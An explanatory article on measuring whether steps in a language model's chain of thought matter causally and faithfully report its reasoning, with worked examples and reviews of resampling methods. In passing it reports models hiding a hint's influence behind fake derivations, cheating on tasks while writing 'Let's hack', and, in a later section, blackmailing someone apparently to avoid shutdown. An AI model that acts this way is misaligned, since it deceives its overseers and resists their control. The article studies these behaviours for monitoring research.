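# Causal importance and faithfulness of the steps in a language model's chain of thought

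## How a model writes its reasoning, and two questions to ask about each step

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Researchers also call it a reasoning trace, or just a trace. It usually resembles a person's working on paper, in which the model restates the question, picks a plan, does some sums, expresses doubt about them and checks them. Writing a trace improves the model's answers, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear which sentences cause the improvement, and whether the sentences correctly describe how the model got its answer.

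Models have produced such text on request for years. A reasoning model is trained to write long traces by default. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a highly rewarded final answer. In the standard version, the reward does not depend directly on the trace, so training favours traces that help the model reach good answers, but does not directly favour traces that describe anything accurately.

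### One token at a time

A small invented problem will serve for the whole section. A pack of five child's tickets costs 20 pounds, and an adult's ticket costs twice as much as a child's. What do one child's ticket and one adult's ticket cost together? A model might write this trace:

1. A child's ticket costs 20 ÷ 5 = 4 pounds.
2. An adult's ticket costs 2 × 4 = 8 pounds.
3. Together they cost 4 + 8 = 12 pounds.

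The model writes its reasoning one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The network takes all the text so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text.

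A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature τ, the routine raises each probability p to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that after "20 ÷ 5 =" the model gives "4" a probability of 0.8 and "5" a probability of 0.2. At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.6, they become about 0.91 and 0.09, and near zero the routine picks "4" almost every time.

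All later tokens depend on the token drawn. If the model happens to draw "5", it will probably go on to write 10 and then 15, unless it notices the slip and goes back. One prompt therefore has a distribution of traces, some ending in 12 and some in 15. *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (2025), a paper on running reasoning models efficiently, notes that repeated trials of the same request also vary greatly in length. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue against interpreting a model from a single trace, because one sample provides little evidence of what caused what.

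There are too many possible traces to list, so experimenters estimate the probability of each final answer by sampling. They cut a trace at some point and have the model continue from there to a final answer many times. Each continuation is called a rollout. If 50 of 100 rollouts end in 12, the estimated probability of 12 from that point is 50%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

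The experimenter must also choose how to divide the trace into steps. A step is usually a sentence and sometimes a paragraph. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for sentences because single tokens are too fragmentary and a paragraph is more likely to combine several pieces of reasoning. The ticket trace has three steps, but real traces are much longer. Their traces on hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

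### Hidden states and attention

The network computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token and revises it layer by layer. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states, or activations. The last token's vector after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

Attention adds information from earlier tokens' vectors to the current token's vector. In each layer, several attention heads do this in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" vector and a "value" vector for every token it has access to. It scores each of these tokens by how well its key matches the query, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors using those weights. For example, when the model is about to write the sum in step 3, some head may put most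 of its weight on the "4" and the "8".

A token cannot attend to later tokens. The network enforces this with a mask that sets the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. An experimenter can use the same kind of mask to stop later tokens from attending to a chosen step while leaving the step's text in place.

An intermediate result can reach the answer in two ways. The model can write it down, as it wrote "4", and take it in again as text. Or the result can stay in the hidden states of earlier tokens, where later tokens can access it through attention but readers of the trace can't see it. Korbak and colleagues explain that this second route has a limit. Information within the network only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a calculation with more consecutive stages than the layers can accommodate has to pass through the written text at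 some point. Writing a token carries a result back to the first layer, where the computation can continue. Dividing 20 by 5 and doubling the result takes far fewer stages than a large model's layers can accommodate, so the model may not need the text for problems of this size.

### How far apart two sets of answers are

To say how much a step matters, one needs a number for the difference between two distributions of answers, such as those just before and just after the step. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same possible answers, it is

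KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all answers a. In words: for each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the answer's probability under p. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, gives an intuition for it. Suppose the data really follow p. The divergence then reflects how badly q would do as an explanation of them, and it is zero when the two distributions match exactly.

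Say that before step 1 of the ticket trace half the rollouts end in 12 and half in 15, and that after it 90% end in 12 and 10% in 15. With p as the distribution before and q as the one after,

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Shlens uses base-2 logarithms, which give the same quantity in bits, here 0.74. For comparison, a shift from 50% to 60% is about 0.02 nats, and a shift from 50% to 53% is slightly under 0.002 nats.

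The measure is not symmetric. Exchanging p and q in the example changes the result from 0.511 to 0.368, so a study has to state which order it uses. The measure also doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt, so a step that moved the rollouts from an even split to 90% for the wrong answer would also score 0.511. Under the conventions in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), an answer that p never gives adds nothing to the sum, but an answer that p sometimes gives and q never does makes the sum infinite. With sampled answers, this may happen by chance, since an answer with a true probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 rollouts more than a third of the time.

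### Direct, indirect and total effect

A step can influence the answer by several routes. In the ticket trace, the child's price from step 1 enters the final sum both directly and through the adult's price in step 2. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a medical example with the same structure. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis, so whether the pill is dangerous depends on which routes one counts.

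The total effect of a change is its effect through all routes. To find the direct effect, we make the change but hold everything between the changed item and the outcome at its original value. To find the indirect effect, we leave the item unchanged and give everything in between the values it would have taken after the change. The table shows these effects when step 1 changes from 4 pounds to 5. The last column shows what would happen if step 3 multiplied the two prices instead of adding them. We will use this case below.

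| | Child's price | Adult's price | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Step 1 changed, step 2 follows (total) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Step 1 changed, step 2 held (direct) | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 |
| Step 1 kept, step 2 as if changed (indirect) | 4 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

For the sum, the total effect of 3 pounds equals the direct effect of 1 plus the indirect effect of 2. For the product, the total effect is 18, but the direct and indirect effects are only 8 each, because the remaining 2 appears only when both prices rise together. Pearl points out that the indirect effect equals the total minus the direct effect in linear systems, but not necessarily in others. Language models are not linear, so subtracting a measured direct effect from a measured total effect does not give the effect that went through the later steps.

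In experiments on real traces, the outcome is a distribution of answers rather than a single number, but the distinction between total and direct effects still applies. As Bogdan and colleagues point out, rewriting everything after a step gives its total effect, while blocking attention to the step is an attempt to isolate its direct effect.

### The two questions

Take any step in a trace. Would the answer have been different without it? And does the step truly report what produced the answer?

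The first question is how important the step is, meaning how much it changes the distribution of final answers. Deleting the step, altering a number in it, and having the model write something else at that point can give quite different results, so the question has a definite answer only once the experimenter specifies the comparison. The second question is whether the step is faithful. The word has several senses in this literature, but here it means that the process the step describes is the one that took place.

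These are separate questions, because a step can drive the answer without explaining it. Suppose the prompt in the ticket problem also contains the remark "My friend thinks the total is 15." The model then writes that a child's ticket costs 20 ÷ 5 = 5 pounds, that an adult's ticket costs 10, and that together they cost 15. Suppose also that no division took place. Instead, the network worked backwards from the friend's 15 to the child's price that would produce it, and wrote that price, 5, as the result of a division.

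The answer depends on step 1. If the experimenter changes the 5 to a 4, the later steps compute 8 and then 12. However, step 1 does not show what produced the answer, because the 5 came from the friend's remark, which appears nowhere in the trace.

A careful reader would catch the bad arithmetic in this version. But suppose the friend suggests 12, which is correct. The network again works backwards from the friend's answer, gets 4, and writes "20 ÷ 5 = 4" as step 1. The arithmetic is now right, but the step is still a false report of how the network got 4. Changing the step would still change the answer.

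A step can also be an accurate report and yet make no difference by the deletion test. In the same example without the friend, suppose the model really does the division in step 1 and uses the written 4 afterwards. If we delete that step, the prompt still contains the 20 pounds and the five tickets, so the model may well do the division while writing step 2 and reach 12 as before.

Macar and colleagues make the same distinction: text in a trace can causally affect what a model does even if it does not straightforwardly explain how the model works internally.

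### Why it matters which steps count

Much of the interest comes from people who read traces to check on models. Korbak and colleagues describe chain-of-thought monitoring, where an automated system reads a model's trace and flags signs of harmful intent. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. Monitoring has caught real misbehaviour, partly because models planning to cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues expect some misbehaviour to get past a monitor, and they do not claim that traces are complete.

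Developers do rely on the chain of thought, though. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, state that OpenAI has so far relied on it for monitoring, and conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. Monitoring mostly requires answering the question about faithfulness. Importance is easier to measure, and Korbak and colleagues suggest using it as a clue to faithfulness. If changes to a trace rarely change the output, the trace may be more a display of reasoning than the reasoning the model used. The ticket example suggests some caution about that inference, and more about its converse.

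The other group of readers wants traces to be shorter. A model has to run once for every token it writes, so a longer trace takes more time and compute. If many steps have no effect on the result, cutting them seems to save compute without changing the answer, and for this purpose readers need to know almost nothing beyond each step's importance. But shortening traces can conflict with monitoring them. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising length in training might cause a model to leave important reasoning steps out of its trace. If the model can do the skipped work in its hidden states, its answers may stay just as good while the trace omits sentences needed for monitoring.

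## What it can mean for written reasoning to be faithful

So far, we have called a step faithful if it describes the process that actually took place. Most researchers mean something like this, but their experiments often test something narrower, such as whether editing the trace changes the answer, so two papers that both report unfaithful reasoning can have found quite different things.

At least four senses are in use:

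- the answer depends on the trace;
- the trace discloses the factors that drove the answer;
- the links that the trace states between its steps are the links the model relies on;
- the trace is a correct simplified model of the computation inside the network.

A trace can meet one of these standards and fail another. None of them is the same as being convincing.

### Faithful and plausible

A trace is plausible if it convinces a reader, but whether it is faithful depends on what the model did, which the reader can't see. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation may well help a doctor check the diagnosis. But the model did not reach the diagnosis that way, so the explanation is a poor guide to what it will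 do with the next patient.

Written reasoning can also be faithful but unconvincing. Suppose the model in the ticket problem subtracts where it should divide, and writes "A child's ticket costs 20 − 5 = 15 pounds." A careful reader would reject this step, but it accurately reports what the model did. Asking people how good the reasoning looks therefore won't reveal whether it is faithful.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep the different criteria for a good interpretation separate. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic. This matters more for the long traces of later reasoning models. Under a strict yes-or-no standard, one false sentence would make an entire 144-sentence trace unfaithful.

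Many researchers rely on traces being faithful. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, mostly from mid-2024 to mid-2025, using excerpts from each. It classified 217 of them as building a method or a safety argument that would fail if the traces were unfaithful, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### The answer depends on the trace

A model gives answer a to question q after reasoning trace c with probability p(a | q, c). The answer depends on the trace if replacing c with another trace c′ changes the distribution over answers.

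This condition is too easy to satisfy, because many models would probably change their answer if c′ simply gave a different one. As with importance, the experimenter has to specify which replacements count and compare the answers before and after. If changing the 4 in step 1 of the ticket trace to a 5 changes the total from 12 to 15, the answer depends on the trace.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this sense matters because, if a system does not use a chain of thought to reason, any chain we get it to produce plays no role in the system. We could still try to train the system to report its internal states accurately, but the chain of thought would have no special standing as a record of its thinking.

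Dependence is a weak standard, though. As in the earlier example, the number in step 1 may have come from a friend's suggestion rather than a division. An answer could even depend on having some text in that position, whatever the text says.

### The trace discloses what drove the answer

One sense of faithfulness is completeness. A chain of thought is complete if it includes every decisive factor as a reason for the answer. A factor is decisive if changing it would shift the distribution of answers by more than some stated amount.

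In this test, the experimenter first changes a factor in the prompt to see whether it was decisive, then checks whether the trace mentions it. Suppose 80% of rollouts end in 15 when the prompt includes the friend's remark that the total is 15, and only 10% do without it. The remark was decisive, so a trace that describes only dividing and doubling is incomplete.

What counts as disclosure is not always obvious. "My friend says 15, but let me work it out" mentions the friend's remark without disclosing any influence from it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint does not by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful.

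No trace can list everything the answer depended on, which would include the rules of arithmetic and the meaning of words like "ticket". Barez and colleagues ask only that it include the critical causes. They also grant that a monitor can work with a less complete trace, since it needs only some sign of malicious intent in the text.

Whether faithfulness includes completeness is partly a matter of terminology. Barez and colleagues include it, but *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* lists making chain-of-thought methods more faithful and more complete as separate aims, which suggests that a trace could be faithful without being complete. Two people might therefore agree on every fact about an omitted hint and still disagree about whether the trace was faithful.

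### The stated links are the ones the model relies on

Traces often use words like "so" and "therefore" to present one step as following from another. We can draw an arrow from step i to step j if the trace presents j as using i. The ticket trace has three arrows, one from the child's price to the adult's price and one from each price to the total.

A second set of arrows has one from i to j only if i has a direct effect on j. The stated links match the model's links if the two sets are the same.

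Suppose the model writes "4 + 8 = 12" but gets the 12 by tripling the child's price. If the experimenter changes the adult's price from 8 to 10 and leaves the child's price alone, the model still gives 12. The sums in the original trace are all correct, and the answer does depend on step 1 of the trace. The only false part is the claim that the model added the adult's price to get the total.

Barez and colleagues describe a failure of this kind that a reader can spot. A model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 instead of 13. A few lines later, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides, with no mention of a correction. The written reasoning presents the perimeter as following from the earlier calculation, but the 13 must have come from somewhere else.

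Bogdan and colleagues produced rough versions of both sets of arrows. They had GPT-4o list, for each sentence, the earlier sentences whose results or ideas it clearly uses. They also measured how much each sentence changes the probability that a given later sentence appears. In one trace, the model counts digits in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39, and any reader would have drawn that arrow. The sentence that adds up all the 4's lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22, a link that is unlikely to be stated in a trace. These measurements capture total effects, so they don't quite match the arrows the definition requires.

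### The trace is a correct causal abstraction

Barez and colleagues give the most demanding definition, in which a faithful explanation describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the output. A causal abstraction is a simplified causal model of a more complicated system. Its variables stand for parts of that system, and changing one of those parts must affect the system as the simplified model predicts.

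The ticket trace amounts to a model with three variables, the child's price C, the adult's price A and the total T:

C = pack price ÷ number of tickets, A = 2 × C, T = C + A.

To claim that this is an abstraction of the network, a researcher has to say which hidden states stand for each of C, A and T. The claim is correct if setting those hidden states to any value has the effect the equations predict.

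One way to test this is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a second problem in which the pack costs 30 pounds, so that C is 6, and then copies the hidden states that stand for C from the second run into the first. According to the equations, A should now be 12 and T should be 18. If the network answers 18, that supports the abstraction. If it still answers 12, either the researcher picked the wrong hidden states or the network does not use the child's price as the trace describes. A proper test would repeat this for many pairs of problems and for each variable.

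An abstraction may leave out a great deal, and Barez and colleagues do not expect a trace to report every internal computation. A lot depends on how detailed a claim the trace makes. They recount a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. "I added the two numbers" would have been a correct abstraction, whereas the story about carrying was not. (The model gave this description after answering, so it wasn't a chain of thought in the strict sense.)

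Evidence from inside the network can also mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied explanations that models gave after answering a question whose prompt cited an expert in favour of a wrong option. In one model, a direction in the hidden states predicted, with an R² of 0.95, which option the expert had named, and editing the states along this direction had a large effect. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the direction carrying the right information, so the large effect does not prove that the model was using that information.

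A trace can be a correct abstraction even if the answer does not depend on the text. A network could work out 4, 8 and 12 in its hidden states before it writes anything, and then write the three steps as a true account of what it did. Editing the text would not change the answer, because the network had already computed it, but the hidden states would still pass the interchange test.

### The four requirements in "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability"

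Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) published the first version of this paper on 15 July 2025. Only the 2026 revision defines faithfulness in terms of causal abstraction, and it breaks faithfulness down into four requirements.

Causal relevance applies to individual steps. If we can replace an assertion with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the assertion was causally irrelevant.

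Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the written reasoning and not from something else. For example, a prompt might describe a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm and falsely state that its three sides add up to 32 cm. The model correctly finds a hypotenuse of 13 cm, which gives a perimeter of 30 cm. If it then copies the 32 from the prompt without mentioning the false statement, its conclusion does not come from the written reasoning, even though the earlier steps are correct.

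Completeness is the requirement already described, but limited to critical causes. Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards for its subject, such as logic or legal constraints.

Soundness fits badly with the other three requirements. In 2025, Barez and colleagues listed it first and called an explanation faithful if it was both procedurally correct and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process. By that definition, the model that subtracts 5 from 20 and says so is unfaithful, which seems wrong, since it reported its mistake truthfully. In their 2026 revision, they concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a paragraph later they call all four requirements jointly necessary. It is hard to see how both can be true. The revision avoids the problem in its short summary, which calls an explanation faithful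 if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. That seems the better definition, and it makes soundness a separate merit of the model's reasoning.

A second difficulty is defining a "step". The negation test edits the written text, but elsewhere in the revision, Barez and colleagues propose finding the activations that correspond to a step and testing whether those affect the answer. The two tests give different results for the network that calculates first and then writes a true account, because its answer depends on the computations that the written steps describe, not on the written steps themselves. A definition based on causal abstraction seems to require the test on activations, but most experiments on traces edit the text.

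### What importance shows under each sense

The table shows whether an important step is necessary or sufficient for faithfulness in each sense.

| Sense of faithful | Importance is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the trace | Sufficient, not necessary | One step that moves the answer proves dependence, but two steps that repeat the same result can each score zero. |
| The trace discloses what drove the answer | Neither | An influential step can hide the friend's remark, and a sentence admitting to the remark can have no effect of its own. |
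| The stated links match the model's links | Neither | A step's effect on the answer does not show which later steps it passed through. |
| The trace is a correct causal abstraction | Neither | The score comes from changing text, while the definition concerns what happens inside the network. |

Measuring importance still helps indirectly with assessing completeness. The comparison used to measure a step's importance can also be applied to part of the prompt, to show which factors were decisive and so which ones the trace should mention. The last two senses require other measurements, either from one step to another or within the network, and a step's effect on the answer cannot replace them.

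In the next table, we return to the plain sense of "faithful", where a step is faithful if it correctly reports what the model did. A step is important here if the answer changes when we alter what the step says and let the model continue. All four cases are invented and use the ticket problem.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Important** | The model divides 20 by 5, writes 4 and builds the total on it. | The model guesses 4, writes it up as a division and builds the total on it. |
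| **Not important** | Already settled on 12, the model really does multiply 5 × 4 to check the price. | The model remembers 12 from its training data and writes a division it never did. |

If an experimenter changes the 4 to a 5 in either of the top two cases, the total changes to 15. In either of the bottom two, the answer stays at 12. The experiment therefore distinguishes the rows but not the columns. Importance could still be a decent guide to faithfulness in practice if real traces mostly fall into the top left and bottom right cells, but whether they do is an empirical question.

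### Who equates the two notions and who separates them

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, come close to equating the dependence and causal abstraction senses. They describe faithfulness as the written reasoning reflecting the computation that produces the answer, which is near the causal abstraction sense, but they measure dependence. They alter the numbers in a step and see how much this changes the model's confidence in its original answer. They call steps with almost no effect decorative, and by their threshold over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on the MATH benchmark were decorative. They take this to suggest that much of a trace may not be a faithful record of the computation. But their score would also label the genuine check in the table decorative, even though that check is an accurate report.

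*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, similarly treats two separate claims as one. Its evidence for unfaithfulness includes findings that traces often serve as rationalisation after the fact "rather than the causal driver of predictions". But the guess written up as a division is a rationalisation that also drives the answer.

Barez and colleagues treat influence as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They call a chain of thought "causal" if its steps correspond to activations that measurably affect the later steps and the answer. Such a chain is better than one padded with irrelevant steps, but it can still be unfaithful if it leaves out important pathways.

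The "necessary" half of this view is open to question. In one of their examples, a trace explains that the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" does not change the model's answer, so they count the step as causally irrelevant. But they explain this result by saying that the model may reach 12 by several routes at once. If so, the deleted step may have accurately described one of those routes.

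Barez and colleagues changed their account of another example between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their paper. In the example, a prompt suggests that the answer to a trigonometry problem is 4, and the model writes a derivation that ends in 4. In 2025, they wrote that the intermediate steps had little causal impact on the answer. In 2026, they wrote that the model worked backwards from the suggested 4 and chose an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there. The second criticism is different because a number chosen to lead to 4 may well influence the answer. The trace is misleading because it leaves out where the number came from.

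In a later version of *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues present their measures as a way to avoid disputes about whether the text is faithful. This is reasonable, since one can measure how a sentence affects the rest of the trace without knowing whether the sentence is true. But this approach also limits what their results can support. If a sentence stating a plan strongly affects the answer, we know that writing the sentence matters, but we still don't know whether the model chose the plan for the reasons it gave.

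Macar and colleagues explicitly distinguish causal importance from faithfulness, but they still use importance as evidence about a model's reasons. They studied a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Removing the content of sentences about self-preservation from the traces barely affected whether the model chose blackmail, with KL divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. They conclude that these sentences look more like rationalisations than causes.

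The result shows that writing the sentences made little difference. It is weaker evidence about the motive itself, because the scenario in the prompt could trigger something like self-preservation in the hidden states whether or not the model wrote about it. Macar and colleagues cautiously say that their finding raises questions about how much self-preservation really influences the model.

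## Measuring importance by resampling the rest of the reasoning

One way to measure a step's effect is to compare two sets of rollouts, one starting just after the step and the other just before it. The difference in how often each answer appears shows how writing the step changed the model's chance of reaching that answer. The model writes all the new text, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a replacement for the step.

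An early version of the method worked token by token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took a single response from GPT-3.5 and looked up, at each position t, which tokens w the model could plausibly have written there. They sampled continuations after each of these tokens and averaged the answers, weighting each token by its probability:

o_t = Σ p(w | text before t) × o_{t,w},

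where the sum runs over the tokens w, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of answers after token w. They were looking for "forking tokens", where this distribution changes abruptly. In one question, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were as unremarkable as a punctuation mark or a space.

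Later work mostly studied sentences and paragraphs rather than tokens, and it produced several scores, each meant to fix a fault in another. We can compare these scores using an invented problem. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5? There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but the ten multiples of 10 belong to both groups, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. Counting those ten numbers twice gives 70. Suppose a model writes "Some numbers are in both groups, so I must not count them twice" early in its trace, and "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" several sentences later. We will call these steps the plan and the sum.

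### Forcing an early answer

The simplest score needs no further reasoning from the model. The experimenter stops the trace, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model says. Repeating this gives a distribution of forced answers, F. The forced-answer importance of a step is

KL(F_before ‖ F_after).

Suppose every forced answer is either 60 or 70. If the share that are 60 rises from 20% just before the plan to 25% just after it, the plan scores 0.007 nats. The plan has barely helped because the model has had no chance to carry it out. If the share rises from 30% just before the sum to 95% just after it, the sum scores 1.50 nats.

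These scores are misleading about where the model's success came from, because once it had the plan, it would almost certainly have gone on to write the sum. Bogdan and colleagues point out that, in general, if an answer depends on a sentence that the model reliably writes late in the trace, forced answers will be poor at every point before that sentence and won't show the importance of the earlier steps.

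### Letting the model continue

Resampling importance repairs this fault by letting the model finish its reasoning. The experimenter samples, say, 100 rollouts from just before the step and 100 from just after it, and computes

KL(P_before ‖ P_after),

where P is the distribution of final answers over complete rollouts. In the example, 85 of the 100 rollouts after the plan reach 60. Of the 100 rollouts from just before it, 53 do. The plan's resampling importance is 0.29 nats.

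However, in 50 of the 100 rollouts from before the plan, the model's next sentence means much the same as the plan, for instance "Multiples of 10 appear twice, so I'll subtract them", and 43 of these reach 60. These rollouts are little help in measuring what happens without the idea, because they still contain it. In the other 50, the model writes something different, such as "There are 50 even numbers", and only 10 reach 60.

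Counterfactual importance therefore keeps only the second group:

KL(P_different ‖ P_after).

Here the probability of 60 is 0.20 without the plan and 0.85 with it, and the score rises to 1.05 nats. The score of 0.29 compares writing the plan with resampling the next sentence, which would produce the same idea half the time. The score of 1.05 compares reasoning that has the idea at this point with reasoning that lacks it there.

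The unfiltered score seems to underestimate the importance of sentences that keep coming back in similar form, although Bogdan and colleagues write that it may overestimate their importance. If the similar alternatives lead to the same answers as the original step, including them always brings P_before closer to P_after, so the score can only be too low as a measure of what the idea contributes.

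The filter requires a rule for when two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. They counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below 0.8. They chose this threshold because it was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements in the data count as different by construction. Macar and colleagues also used a median, but with another embedding model, so a pair of sentences that counts as different in one study might not in the other. This method is particularly worrying for sentences with numbers, since "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" and "50 + 20 − 10 = 50" may well have very similar vectors, although the second is wrong.

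### When the idea comes back later

Even after the filter, a rollout can leave out the plan and still reach the same idea ten sentences later. Suppose that in 12 of the 50 rollouts that began differently, the model lists the multiples of 5, finds that half of them are even, and corrects its count. Counterfactual importance treats these 12 as rollouts without the idea, so the plan's score understates the importance of the idea behind it.

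Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly. They cut the trace at the step and resample. If the new text contains a sentence close in meaning to the original, they cut at that sentence and resample again, continuing until the content stops reappearing or they reach a maximum number of rounds. A step's resilience is the number of rounds in which its content reappears. A passing remark disappears at once and scores zero, while an idea that is hard to avoid when solving the problem may reappear many times.

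The procedure also supplies rollouts in which the content appears neither at the original position nor anywhere after it. Macar and colleagues use these for what they call counterfactual++ importance:

KL(P_absent ‖ P_after).

In the example, the experimenter resamples each of the 12 rollouts from the point where the idea returned, repeating this until the idea no longer returns. If 2 of the 50 rollouts now reach 60, perhaps because the model listed every number, the score is 1.66 nats.

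When the idea reappears, the experimenter cuts the trace there rather than discarding the whole rollout. This matters because a model that reaches 60 has usually noticed the overlap, so discarding every rollout that mentions it would mostly remove successes. The plan would then look more important partly because of this filtering.

The extra work can change the results. On the blackmail traces described earlier, ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly equal for all sentence types, but the ++ version gave higher scores to sentences that state a plan.

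### Advantage

Even with these refinements, KL doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. It also counts changes that have nothing to do with the answer of interest. Suppose 50% of rollouts reach the correct answer, 60, both before and after a step, but the step changes the share ending in 70 from 40% to 10% and the share ending in 80 from 10% to 40%. The score is 0.42 nats, although the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed.

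Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a signed measure from reinforcement learning instead. The experimenter picks one outcome, such as a correct final answer. The value V(s) of a partial trace s is the probability that the model reaches this outcome if it continues from s. Q(s,a) is the same probability once the model has added step a. The step's advantage is

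A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The plan's advantage is 0.85 − 0.53 = 0.32, so writing the plan raised the chance of reaching 60 by 32 percentage points. A harmful step has a negative advantage. Estimating advantage takes no more sampling than estimating resampling importance, because Q(s,a) is the value of the trace one step later.

Du and colleagues calculate advantage towards two outcomes, a correct answer and an answer that matches the one in the original trace, whether or not that answer was right. They call the second self-advantage. If the trace containing the plan had gone wrong later and ended in 70, the plan's self-advantage would be 0.15 − 0.47 = −0.32. Self-advantage is more relevant for explaining what a model did, and Du and colleagues use it for most of their results.

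Advantage has no filter for meaning, but a short derivation connects it to the filtered measure. Let π be the probability that the model writes step a next, and let Q′ be the average probability of success when it writes anything else. The value before the step is a weighted average of the two cases:

V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′.

Subtracting this from Q gives A = (1 − π)(Q − Q′), or

Q − Q′ = A / (1 − π).

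The left-hand side is the signed counterpart of counterfactual importance. If we count the 50 similar sentences as the same step, then π is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. Counting directly gives 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. The results differ slightly because 86% of the similar alternatives reached 60, not 85%. Du and colleagues did not test the filtered version because it is hard to decide which steps count as different.

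In this formula, a step's advantage also depends on how predictable the step is. If the model would write the plan 95% of the time, the plan's advantage would be only about 0.03, even if the difference between having it and not having it were still 65 points. A low advantage can therefore mean either that the step was useless or that the model was almost certain to write it.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

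The choice of measure determines which kinds of sentence rank as most important. Bogdan and colleagues compared forced-answer and counterfactual importance on traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with about 14 billion parameters. They chose ten problems from the MATH dataset of competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 in total, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. They excluded sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer.

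GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types by function. About a third were calculations, and about a fifth recalled facts. Plans made up 15.5%, and another 14% were what Bogdan and colleagues call uncertainty management, meaning expressions of doubt and decisions to backtrack.

Calculations had the highest average importance when measured with forced answers. Plans and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than both calculations and recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues also found this second pattern when they repeated the resampling on the same ten problems with a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

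The counting example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose that just before the model writes the sum, 95% of its rollouts already reach 60, and writing the sum raises this to 97%.

| Step | Forced-answer importance (nats) | Resampling importance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 0.007 | 0.29 |
| The sum | 1.50 | 0.006 |

A forced answer depends on what the model has already worked out, so the sentence that works it out gets a high score. Full rollouts depend on what the model will work out later, which an earlier plan may already have determined. Bogdan and colleagues give this explanation for the calculations in their data, and another of their findings supports it. When they resampled a calculation, the model wrote something similar to the original more often than when they resampled a plan or an expression of doubt.

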